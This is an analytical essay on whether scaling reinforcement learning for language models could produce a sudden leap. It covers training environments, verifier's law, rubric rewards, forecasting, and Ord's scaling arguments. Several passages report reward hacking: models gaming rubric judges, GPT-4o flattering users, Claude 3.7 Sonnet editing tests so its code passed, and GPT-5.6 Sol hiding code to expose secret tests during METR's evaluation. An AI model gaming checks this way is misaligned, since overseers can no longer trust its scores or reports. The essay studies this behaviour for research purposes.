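Some optimists accept that the simulators are missing and propose building them. In June 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil predicted in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that RL would soon repeat what happened to pretraining in 2020. Before GPT-3, developers adapted a language model to each task separately. GPT-3 was trained on so much text that it could attempt a new task after a few examples in the prompt. The three, who founded Mechanize, think today's RL is at the earlier stage. It trains models on a narrow range of tasks, and the skills don't carry over well to others. They expect training across thousands of varied environments to produce models that adapt quickly to new tasks.

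Barnett and his co-founders estimate how much practice a model would need if RL were scaled up to match the largest pretraining runs. DeepSeek trained R1 on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person working without a break would need about six years to do them. R1's RL stage used around 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and a run comparable to the largest pretraining runs would use 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times as many. If the number of attempts per problem stays the same, the model needs a thousand times as many tasks, or about 6,000 years of work. Barnett and his co-founders round this to 10,000 and compare it with the human effort that went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

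The comparison probably understates the work, because their six years are continuous, day and night, while software companies count working years of about 2,000 hours. Six thousand continuous years would be about 26,000 working years.

Nobody could write enough training tasks by hand, so one proposal is replication training, in which the model has to reproduce existing software. For example, the model might get a detailed specification for a command-line tool that encrypts files and write its own version. A grading program then runs both versions on, say, 1,000 files and passwords. If every output matches the original's, byte for byte, the attempt earns a reward. If the model's version ignores the specification's special rule for empty files, the outputs for those files will differ and the attempt fails.

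The original program serves the same purpose in this task as the rules do in Go, because it gives an exact answer for any input with almost no computation. Software is also plentiful, and working from a long specification gives models practice in skills they have often lacked, such as following instructions exactly and recovering from their own mistakes over many hours.

Replication training is seriously limited in what it can show about a leap, because every target is something people have already built. A perfect score therefore demonstrates an ability that human programmers have. The model can use a better algorithm than the original, but it gains nothing from this unless the grader also measures speed or memory use. The method looks more like a way to make a very reliable programmer than a way to produce Move 37. Barnett and his colleagues doubt that it would lead directly to the automation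 of all work. They expect strong coders that still fall short at management and open-ended planning, and they concede that writing thorough tests takes a lot of engineering.

### What a practice world costs

An industry has grown up to supply such environments. In a survey for Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories. Their examples include a copy of Airbnb's website, where the agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a copy of Excel, where it must turn raw data into a table of revenue by region. The reported prices vary widely:

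| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computing to train a model on one task (Mechanize's estimate) | About $2,400 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. That would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks at the usual price, if it all went on tasks. R1 used 600,000 mathematics problems, most of them far simpler. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026 is also much larger than Anthropic's environment budget, at about $19 billion, so money is not the tightest constraint. The people Barber and Denain interviewed complained more about quality control. Suppliers can find experts but struggle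 to manage hundreds of them and verify their work. One researcher said many copied websites are so buggy that training on them is useless.

Models can also exploit their graders. The respondents named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. A model asked to fix a bug may search for the published solution or find the fix in a later version of the project. A Go program has no such shortcut, because the result doesn't exist until the game is played.

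The survey also describes how developers keep tasks at about the right difficulty without an opponent of equal strength. They want the current model to solve a task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, because the model learns nothing from a task it always fails, and such a task may be impossible. When the success rate reaches about 70%, they may drop the task and move on to harder ones. Some tasks that the model never solves at first become learnable as it improves. A developer who runs out of hard tasks has to buy more, unless the system can set its own.

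### Shallow copies and deep ones

In *Echoverse* (Microsoft Research, July 2026), Pandya, Gupta and colleagues measured how much the quality of an environment matters for training agents that operate software through a browser, as a person would. The live web is a poor place to train them because it doesn't reset between attempts, limits automated traffic, and hides the records that would show whether an action worked. The most useful applications, such as email and banking, also need a real account, where mistakes would have real effects.

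The team therefore generated working copies of such applications, each with its own database. When the task is to make a booking, the grader compares the database before and after the attempt to check whether a booking with the right listing, dates and number of guests has appeared. A language model makes the final comparison, so an answer of $288 can match a record of $287.62. The model is given only the result and the reference, not the agent's own account of what happened, so the agent can't earn a reward by falsely claiming success.

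Pandya and colleagues call an environment deep if every workflow it is meant to teach can run from start to finish and leave a checkable trace. A copy of a banking site can be deep even if it lacks features that no task uses. A booking site that can't record the number of guests is shallow, even if it has many pages. In one comparison, training on shallow copies lowered an agent's accuracy on real websites from 80% to 75%, while training on deep copies of the same kinds of site raised it to 85%. In another, training on deep copies raised accuracy from 48% to 65%. Repairing a single environment raised the score of the model trained on it from 16.2% to 38.5%.

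The gains on real websites are the most relevant evidence here because they show that practice in an imperfect copy can carry over. They don't show agents outperforming people. The main result, a rise from 36.5% to 67.1% across fourteen sets of tests, came from training a fairly small model on successful attempts by a much larger one. The small model ended up within fourteen points of the larger one.

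Pandya and colleagues also ran RL on five of the environments, which raised a held-out score from 58.8% to 68.0%. Before training, they had the starting model try each task four times and kept only the tasks it solved one to three times. The reward combined the database check with a second model's judgement of each step. This partly addresses Karpathy's complaint, since the agent gets feedback before the end of the attempt. But the agent can learn to get high ratings from the second model without doing the task better, whereas AlphaZero's targets came from a search that followed the exact rules of the game.

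The paper contrasts its approach with self-play, which assumes a fixed and correct simulator. In generated software, the application, tasks and graders all start out defective, so the team repairs them during training.

### Will better environments bring a sudden jump?

Mechanize's forecast implies that RL has lacked good environments and will surge once it gets them. In 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued against expecting this surge. It argued that developers had been improving their environments all along, so these improvements were already part of the trend in AI progress. Further improvements would help continue that trend, but they are no reason to expect an extra jump.

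The cost of training supports this view. Redwood estimated that the computing for one hard programming task costs $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 long attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. When a laboratory spends hundreds of dollars on computing for one task, it is already worth spending a comparable sum on making the task good, because a bad task wastes that computing.

One reader thought the estimate was 10 to 100 times too low. Training might involve about 100 updates with about 100 attempts each, and those 10,000 attempts would cost $1,000 to $10,000 at the same prices. Mechanize's figure of $2,400 falls in that range. A higher cost strengthens Redwood's point because it increases the incentive to buy good tasks. The prices in Barber and Denain's survey suggest that laboratories do spend roughly as much on tasks as on computing for them.

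The argument is weaker where one improvement makes the next one easier. Another reader asked why Redwood gave so little weight to AI systems building environments themselves. Echoverse is a step toward this. Its pipeline turns short hand-written descriptions into complete applications, then tests and repairs them automatically. If such pipelines come to produce difficult environments with little human work, the supply could grow much faster than the trend Redwood relied on. Echoverse's twelve environments and small model don't establish that this will happen, and the care each environment needed is a reason to expect gradual gains for now.

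By late 2026, the lack of a simulator is a weak objection for software, and a weaker one than before for office work on a computer, because developers can control the whole application and reset it. Keeping tasks at the right difficulty now depends on money and labour. Credit assignment has changed least. Developers mostly work around it by running more attempts, and they still have no published equivalent of AlphaZero's search.

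The simulator objection still mostly holds where outcomes depend on people or slow physical processes. One of Redwood's readers asked whether training for a month-long job would need an environment that runs for a month. In programming it mostly would not, since code runs in seconds and a model types faster than a person. But if the month is spent waiting for a supplier to consider an offer, the developer must either wait too or write a program that predicts the supplier's answer, in which case the agent will learn to negotiate with the program instead of a real supplier.

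## Can it work where answers cannot be checked?

An agent can learn to use a booking site by practising on a copy, because a program can check the site's database to see whether the booking went through. Much valuable work can't be checked this way, because no database records whether a legal argument is sound or whether a line of research was worth two years of someone's time.

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), proposed a rule about this. The easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. His "verifier's law" has five conditions:

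1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions to the same problem, beyond saying pass or fail.

Finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones meets all five, and Wei expects AI to solve any solvable problem of this kind within a few years. Other tasks meet fewer of the conditions:

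| Task | What checks it | Time to check | What a good score can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at Go | The rules | Almost none | Nothing, if winning is the goal |
| Formal proof | A proof checker | Usually seconds | Whether the formal statement says what the mathematician meant |
| Code with tests | Running the tests | Seconds to minutes | Bugs that no test covers |
| Written argument | A careful expert | Hours | Errors that the expert shares |
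| Research direction | Doing the research | Years | Whether another direction would have led further |

Checking an answer can take longer than producing it. Wei's examples are an essay full of factual claims and a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but would take years to test. Preparation sometimes makes checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests does nearly the same for a program.

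Wei supports the law by pointing out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of them are easy to verify. But he also notes that benchmarks that are hard to verify seldom become popular, so the record contains few cases that would test the law. Easy verification also isn't enough on its own. A proof of a famous open conjecture would meet the first four conditions, but a model that never finds one has nothing to learn from.

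Karpathy's *Verifiability* distinguishes between tasks in a similar way. He argues that a task suits training if the system can restart it at will, make many attempts and get an automatic reward. On other tasks, models have to improve through imitation or through skills that happen to carry over from checkable tasks. Developers have also tried building a substitute for the checker.

### Reward models and model judges

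The oldest substitute for checking answers is a learned reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, note that these models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023) found that as they trained against a reward model, real quality rose, peaked and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. A version of this problem reached users in 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter them excessively. Dylan Patel and AJ (2025), in the industry analysis *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the flattery partly to reinforcement learning on users' preferences.

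A developer can also ask an existing language model to grade each answer, for example from 1 to 10. This saves collecting human comparisons, but the model being trained learns what the grader scores highly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and verbosity among the common ways to exploit such graders. An answer might end with a claim that it is complete and carefully sourced.

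AI labs still use models to judge answers that cannot be checked. According to Patel and AJ, OpenAI trained its Deep Research agent on a mix of checkable tasks and tasks that another model graded, and Alibaba did something similar for Qwen-3 in more than 20 fields.

### Written scoring rubrics

A rubric splits the judgement into smaller questions. Each training prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria, a model judge marks each one as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

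One medical question in Gunjal and colleagues' data asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting everything at once is risky. The rubric awards 5 points for using the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, 4 for explaining why the first dose is partial, and 8 for showing the steps, using the patient's data and interpreting them. An answer that did the arithmetic perfectly but recommended all 780 would get 13 of the 22 points, less a one-point penalty for ignoring the danger, even though most doctors would fail it.

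Gunjal and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts. Their best version showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating, instead of adding up points. On HealthBench, a test of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model trained this way scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model trained on a judge's plain 1–10 rating. But GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the test, so the model may partly have learned that judge's weaknesses. On a multiple-choice science test, which leaves much less room for this, the gain was 7%.

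Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate real gains from the judge's mistakes. They trained models of the same size on medical and scientific questions. At regular points in training, three stronger models graded the answers against the same rubrics. The team then took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and counted how many all three stronger models rejected.

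With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of apparent progress that was false rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. In a typical mistake, a criterion required two things and the judge gave credit to an answer that met only one. With a better training judge, the share didn't grow and stayed between 15% and 28%.

The rubrics were also incomplete, a more basic problem that the better judge did not fix. The three strong models compared medical answers from before and after training. They chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but the untrained model's on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% penalised errors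 or unwanted material. It is much easier to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer can go wrong. All the graders were language models, which may undervalue thoroughness, but a separate count found that the longer answers contained more incorrect claims.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same gap during a single run. On a medical test, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined. Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick works every time. In science, this reduced the fall from the peak over 600 steps from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18.

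In these experiments, a stronger judge showed when to stop. A lab training the world's strongest model has no stronger judge and would have to ask human experts.

### Rewards for research plans

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, did ask human experts, in a field close to the bottom of the table. The team, mostly at Meta, used a language model to extract research goals from published papers, along with ten criteria that a good plan for each goal should meet. A 30-billion-parameter model then wrote plans, and a frozen copy of it graded them. The copy could give a useful grade because only the copy saw the criteria.

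For machine learning, the team trained the model on 6,872 goals. Then 25 experts compared plans from before and after training on 100 new goals, with three experts to each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and the average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts found the new plans more thorough but less feasible. After about step 120, as in other cases, the model's grades for its own plans kept rising but a stronger grader's no longer rose with them, so the team used the version from step 100.

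This is better evidence than scores from model judges, because the experts had no part in the training. But nobody carried out the plans, and people had already chosen the goals, which are much of what makes a research direction good or bad. The criteria also came from what the published researchers had done. A plan that replaced their approach with a better one would lose points, so a Move 37 in research design would probably earn a low reward. Goel and colleagues say that their training may only bring out abilities the model already had.

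### Learning from events that have happened

Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards, which are appealing because they come from real outcomes and need no judge. Forecasting is an unusually clean case because the predicted event either happens or doesn't.

For *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date before it closed and gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date. The model answered with a probability p that the event would happen. The reward was −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

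This formula rewards honesty about uncertainty. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecast of 0.7 gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, which averages 0.21. A forecast of 1 gets a penalty of 0 if the event happens and 1 if it doesn't, which averages 0.30.

In a second experiment the team added about 100,000 automatically generated questions. They tested the model on 1,265 Polymarket questions, all with forecast dates after the last real training question was resolved, so the model couldn't have learned the answers. The table gives the average loss, known as the Brier score.

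| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
| The model before this training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| The trained model | 0.190 |
| Polymarket's prices | 0.151 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model, which was fairly small, and the market. The trained model also beat o1, then one of the leading reasoning models, but only by a modest margin and only by combining seven predictions per question. The best model trained on only the 10,000 real questions scored 0.199. These results are a long way from superhuman forecasting, because the market, which pools the judgement of many people with money at stake, remained far ahead of every model.

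Noisy outcomes also made training unstable. GRPO divides rewards by their spread, so a very bad miss counts for little more than a small one. The model became overconfident and put 39% of its forecasts within ten points of 0% or 100%. Removing the division mostly fixed this, but the model then began to produce gibberish and mix Chinese with English, so the team had to add penalties for that.

### The cost of waiting

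Turtel and colleagues used questions that had already resolved, so they didn't have to wait for the outcomes. They used each question only once, in date order. A forecast on Polymarket rarely changes the event, so one recorded outcome can score any forecast. This works much less well for an agent that gives advice or takes action, because its choices can affect the outcome. If a man went running at five in the morning, the record doesn't show how he would have slept if he had gone swimming at noon. To find out, the agent has to suggest swimming and wait for the result.

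AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, which gave it about 19 results a second. A health agent that got one reward per user every three months would need about 1.2 million users to collect 4.9 million results in a year.

The largest chatbots have far more users than that, but more users don't shorten the three-month wait. If the agent forms an idea from one set of results, it has to wait another three months to test it, so it can build only about four ideas on top of one another in a year. AlphaGo Zero could learn from a new move as soon as the game was over. Each health outcome is also less informative than a win or a loss, since a user's heart rate depends on illness, work and the weather as well as on advice.

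The developer could reward weekly changes in heart rate instead. That would speed up learning, but a weekly change is only a proxy for lasting health.

### When the score rises without the skill

Reward hacking matters to forecasts of a leap because people infer skill from scores. If a model finds a loophole in its training tasks, more compute can raise its scores steeply while adding little ability.

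Code with tests is near the top of the table, but the problem is serious even there. Patel and AJ describe how Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests so that its code would pass. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates leading AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

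The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

- About 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard method.
- Over 270 hours if it counts as success.
- About 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR considers none of the three estimates robust. An estimate of 270 hours would be a sudden break from the earlier trend, while 11.3 hours might not be. The low figure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating, and METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. Finding a hidden test also takes skill, but the tasks were meant to measure a different one. From other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software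 and research tasks.

### Does skill spread from checkable tasks?

If the substitutes stay this weak, the strong form of the leap depends on skill spreading from work that a program can check to work that nothing can check. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of this. It started from a 4-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained and varied the kind of prompt and the kind of reward, keeping the RL algorithm and the number of prompts (5,000) the same. The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems solved, and the percentage of open-ended requests on which a model judge preferred the trained model's answer to a fixed rival's.

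| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat, scored by a learned reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| General-Reasoner: 230,000 checkable questions in many fields | 77.0 | 30.3 | 65.0 |

The second row supports the optimists' case. Practice on mathematics problems, with no reward for style or helpfulness, made the model much better at open-ended requests. Part of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer properly. But a conversational format doesn't explain it, because a model the team trained on 5,000 example conversations scored below the original on both chat tests.

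The last row favours the skeptics. General-Reasoner, which another team trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, did no better at chat than the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. The benefit to chat from training on checkable problems seems to come early and then stop. Rewarding chat directly improved chat far more and mathematics almost as much, except on the hardest competition problems, where training with a program's checks kept a small advantage. A preference model may itself reward correct reasoning to some extent. The scores also come from small models and a model judge, whose preferences may overlap with the reward model's, although the gap remained after adjusting for length and formatting.

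Other evidence is narrower. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on algorithmic puzzles raised results by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry, but a program can check the answers in all of these areas. Goel and colleagues' model, trained on medical research plans, also wrote plans for machine learning that were 15% better in relative terms, but neither field has a checker. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) studied two scheduling and sequence problems with exactly one best answer each. RL improved the scores, but often by reinforcing superficial rules of thumb rather than new ways of reasoning. If that happens within a single checkable problem, a higher score there is a poor guide to what the model will do elsewhere.

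In the result that looks most promising for chat, the reward that worked best came from a model of human preferences, so the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe applies to it.

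## How much improvement does more reinforcement learning compute buy?

Even where a program can check every answer, scaling up RL will lead to a leap only if extra training keeps improving the model at a price developers can afford. In early 2025, Epoch AI expected large gains from raising RL budgets by a few orders of magnitude. That autumn Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, published two arguments that the returns are poor, one based on how little a model can learn from each attempt and the other on the training curves OpenAI released for its reasoning models.

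### What a model can learn from one attempt

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In pretraining, the model guesses the next token and immediately finds out which one the writer used. Picking one token from GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A well-trained model can guess much of this from the preceding text, and in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimates that it therefore gains only about 3 bits per token. As a check, he assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² weights, which can hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and that it saw about 10¹³ tokens of text. This also gives 3 bits per token.

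RL with a pass-or-fail reward gives one result for a whole rollout. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

At a 50% success rate, each term is 0.5 and the total is 1 bit, which is the maximum. At 1%, the terms are 0.066 and 0.014, which add up to only about 0.08 bits because 99 out of 100 attempts fail, as expected. A 99% success rate also gives 0.08 bits, so by this measure, turning a competent model into a very reliable one is slow.

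| Training | Tokens per result | Bits per result | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| RL on reasoning problems, 50% success | 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| RL on reasoning problems, 1% success | 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.000008 |
| RL on long software tasks, 50% success | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.000001 |

The rollout lengths are Ord's rough guesses, since the leading laboratories seldom publish theirs. At a 50% success rate, these guesses imply that pretraining provides between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token as reinforcement learning.

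These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. A reward with partial credit carries more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since the exact wording of a hasty forum comment teaches a model almost nothing useful, while the result of an attempt is always relevant to the task.

AlphaGo Zero is a stronger counterexample than either of these points. It became superhuman in a three-day run of 4.9 million games, whose results contained at most 4.9 million bits, or about 600 kilobytes. But it also learned from its search, which RLVR lacks, so the information limit probably matters more for language models than for Go programs.

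The improvement from more reinforcement learning compute also depends on what the model has to learn. If a pretrained model already knows 1,000 ways to start a kind of problem, picking out the best one takes only about 10 bits of information. Learning an entirely new method could take far more.

Ord reconciles his argument with RL's successes by distinguishing depth from breadth. He thinks RL is very good at learning one narrow task, and that it can pass through the human range without slowing down, as DeepMind's Go and Atari programs did. A system that learns by imitation, as in pretraining, should slow down near the top of that range, where there is less left to copy. But training on one Atari game usually made DeepMind's system worse at learning another, while pretraining teaches thousands of subjects at once, including many that nobody planned. Ord therefore expects RL to bring fewer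 unplanned abilities than pretraining did. This is compatible with the weak form of the leap, in a single domain, and counts against the strong form.

### The square law

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. One plots accuracy against the compute used for RL, and the other against inference compute, which the finished model uses to answer questions. Ord notes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover a factor of 100, but the inference line is about twice as steep. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

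A tenfold increase in inference compute adds about 30 points, while a tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 16. If the RL gain is exactly half the inference gain, matching the effect of multiplying inference compute by k requires multiplying RL compute by k².

For a 10-point gain, inference has to grow by a factor of 10^(10/30), or about 2.2, which makes every answer 2.2 times as expensive. RL compute has to grow by the square of that factor, or about 4.6. For a 60-point gain, the factors are 100 for inference and 10,000 for RL compute.

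Ord checked the rule against o3, the next model. OpenAI's chart shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. Read literally, the o1 chart implies that a 60-point gain takes about 4,000 times as much RL, and the o3 chart about 7,000 times, so 10,000 is a rounded figure for that gain. The rule also predicts that ten times as much RL is worth about √10 (3.2) times as much inference, and o3 matches o1 with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 also matches o3 with a third of the tokens, but this is weaker support because Ord infers the tenfold increase in GPT-5's RL from the pattern he is testing.

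He then compares RL with pretraining, where each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as its predecessor. Two earlier estimates, one of them from board-game programs, suggest that inference compute has to grow about 1,000-fold to give the same improvement. He squares that figure to estimate that RL compute would have to grow a million-fold for one GPT-sized improvement.

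### Why the early gains were cheap

Scaling RL seemed at first to give a large improvement for little extra compute, because RL started from almost none. In this table, pretraining uses 100 units of compute and RL compute grows tenfold in each row.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
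| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

Under the square law, each tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same benefit, about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. The step from 1 to 10 raises training compute by 9%, while the step from 100 to 1,000 raises it by 450%. Ord uses the first two rows to illustrate o1 and o3. He puts xAI's Grok 4 in the third because a chart in its July 2025 launch video showed about equal RL and pretraining compute.

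In October 2025 Ord expected the other leading laboratories to make one more cheap tenfold increase in RL compute. The next month, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he wrote that there might be "a jump or two" left, from 10 or 100 times as much RL, before the cheap gains ended. He calculated that a further GPT-sized improvement through RL alone would take five years of the world's electricity and five new data centres for every chip in the data centre that trained Grok 4.

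The calculation keeps both the pretrained model and the training method fixed, and developers keep improving both.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that more inference often seems a cheaper way to improve on tasks the model can already sometimes solve, but disputes how broadly Ord's conclusions apply.

It objects to the evidence because Ord read slopes off a few points on charts with the axis numbers missing. His November version had already partly addressed this by reproducing a labeled copy of the o1 chart, and the labels confirm the factor of 100. However, both training curves come from one company and one kind of mathematics test.

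Epoch AI also thinks RL has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3, because OpenAI had little reason to economise when RL was a tiny part of its costs. In one controlled study, a newer recipe gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in compute. If OpenAI's gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute doubled, the square law would disappear, because RL and inference would then need the same increase in compute for the same improvement. The study shows that the gain per tenfold increase can change, but it used much less compute than o1 and o3 did, so it doesn't establish how large that gain is at the largest laboratories.

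The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability also falls quickly, by roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. A job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it might cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. This is a good reason to doubt that reasoning models will always be expensive to use, but it helps less with the cost of a leap, since somebody has to train the first model that makes it. Epoch AI adds that small models copied from large ones tend to be brittle, so benchmarks may exaggerate the fall in price.

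Its last point is that RL enables models to do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. Ord largely agrees, but attributes most of the recent gains to inference. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model that he assumes it started from. Sonnet 3.7 scored 34 points higher on hard problems from the MATH benchmark. RL accounted for 6 of those points, measured with answers of the same length, and the other 28 came from answers up to 30 times as long. On two other tests, longer answers accounted for 63% and 92% of the gain.

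RL taught the model to use the longer answers, so the split doesn't measure how much RL contributed. Relying on inference also doesn't weaken the comparison with AlphaZero, since AlphaGo Zero was superhuman only when it searched before each move.

### What controlled experiments found

The study Epoch AI refers to is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) training language models on mathematics problems, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model. After the early part of training, accuracy on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve,

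R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting accuracy, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In their longest run, B was about 1.7 and the ceiling was 64.5%. The model makes half of its possible gain by C_mid, 87% by three times C_mid, and 98% by ten times C_mid. Another tenfold increase in compute would add less than 2% of the possible gain.

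Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training, and its predictions closely matched the model's progress up to 100,000. When they fitted a power law, the usual form for pretraining, to the same data, it wrongly predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

But the ceiling isn't fixed. Storing numbers more precisely in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth as much RL compute. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) recommends asking whether a reported gain comes from a higher ceiling, faster progress to the same ceiling, or a change in how the researchers measured it.

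Curves fitted to small runs are less reliable outside the training subject. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both the S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis to the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter model. The straight line has no ceiling, but the two fits were almost indistinguishable over those steps. When training continued to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute, the model that practised only mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one that practised mathematics and code levelled off. The predictions held up well for mathematics but were unreliable for individual coding and planning tests. An outsider who sees only the middle of a company's curve, as Ord did, therefore can't tell whether it is about to flatten.

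Meta reported in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model also improved along a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Meta measured this on the problems the model trained on, so it is weak evidence of improvement on new ones.

Pretraining affects how much RL can add. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in chess, where it was practical to vary both pretraining and RL. They trained small language models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used RL on puzzles, rewarding them only if every move was right. The better a model predicted human moves after pretraining, the better it solved puzzles after RL. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

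The best division of compute shifted towards RL as the budget grew, with RL's best share rising from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. A company that follows this pattern would increase pretraining and RL together, and each would make the other more useful. Ord's million-fold figure leaves this out, so it probably overstates the compute needed for a large improvement. But the chess models gained little when RL began after too little pretraining. AlphaZero could start from random play in the same game because even a random player wins some games of self-play, whereas a weak model almost never solves a whole puzzle line.

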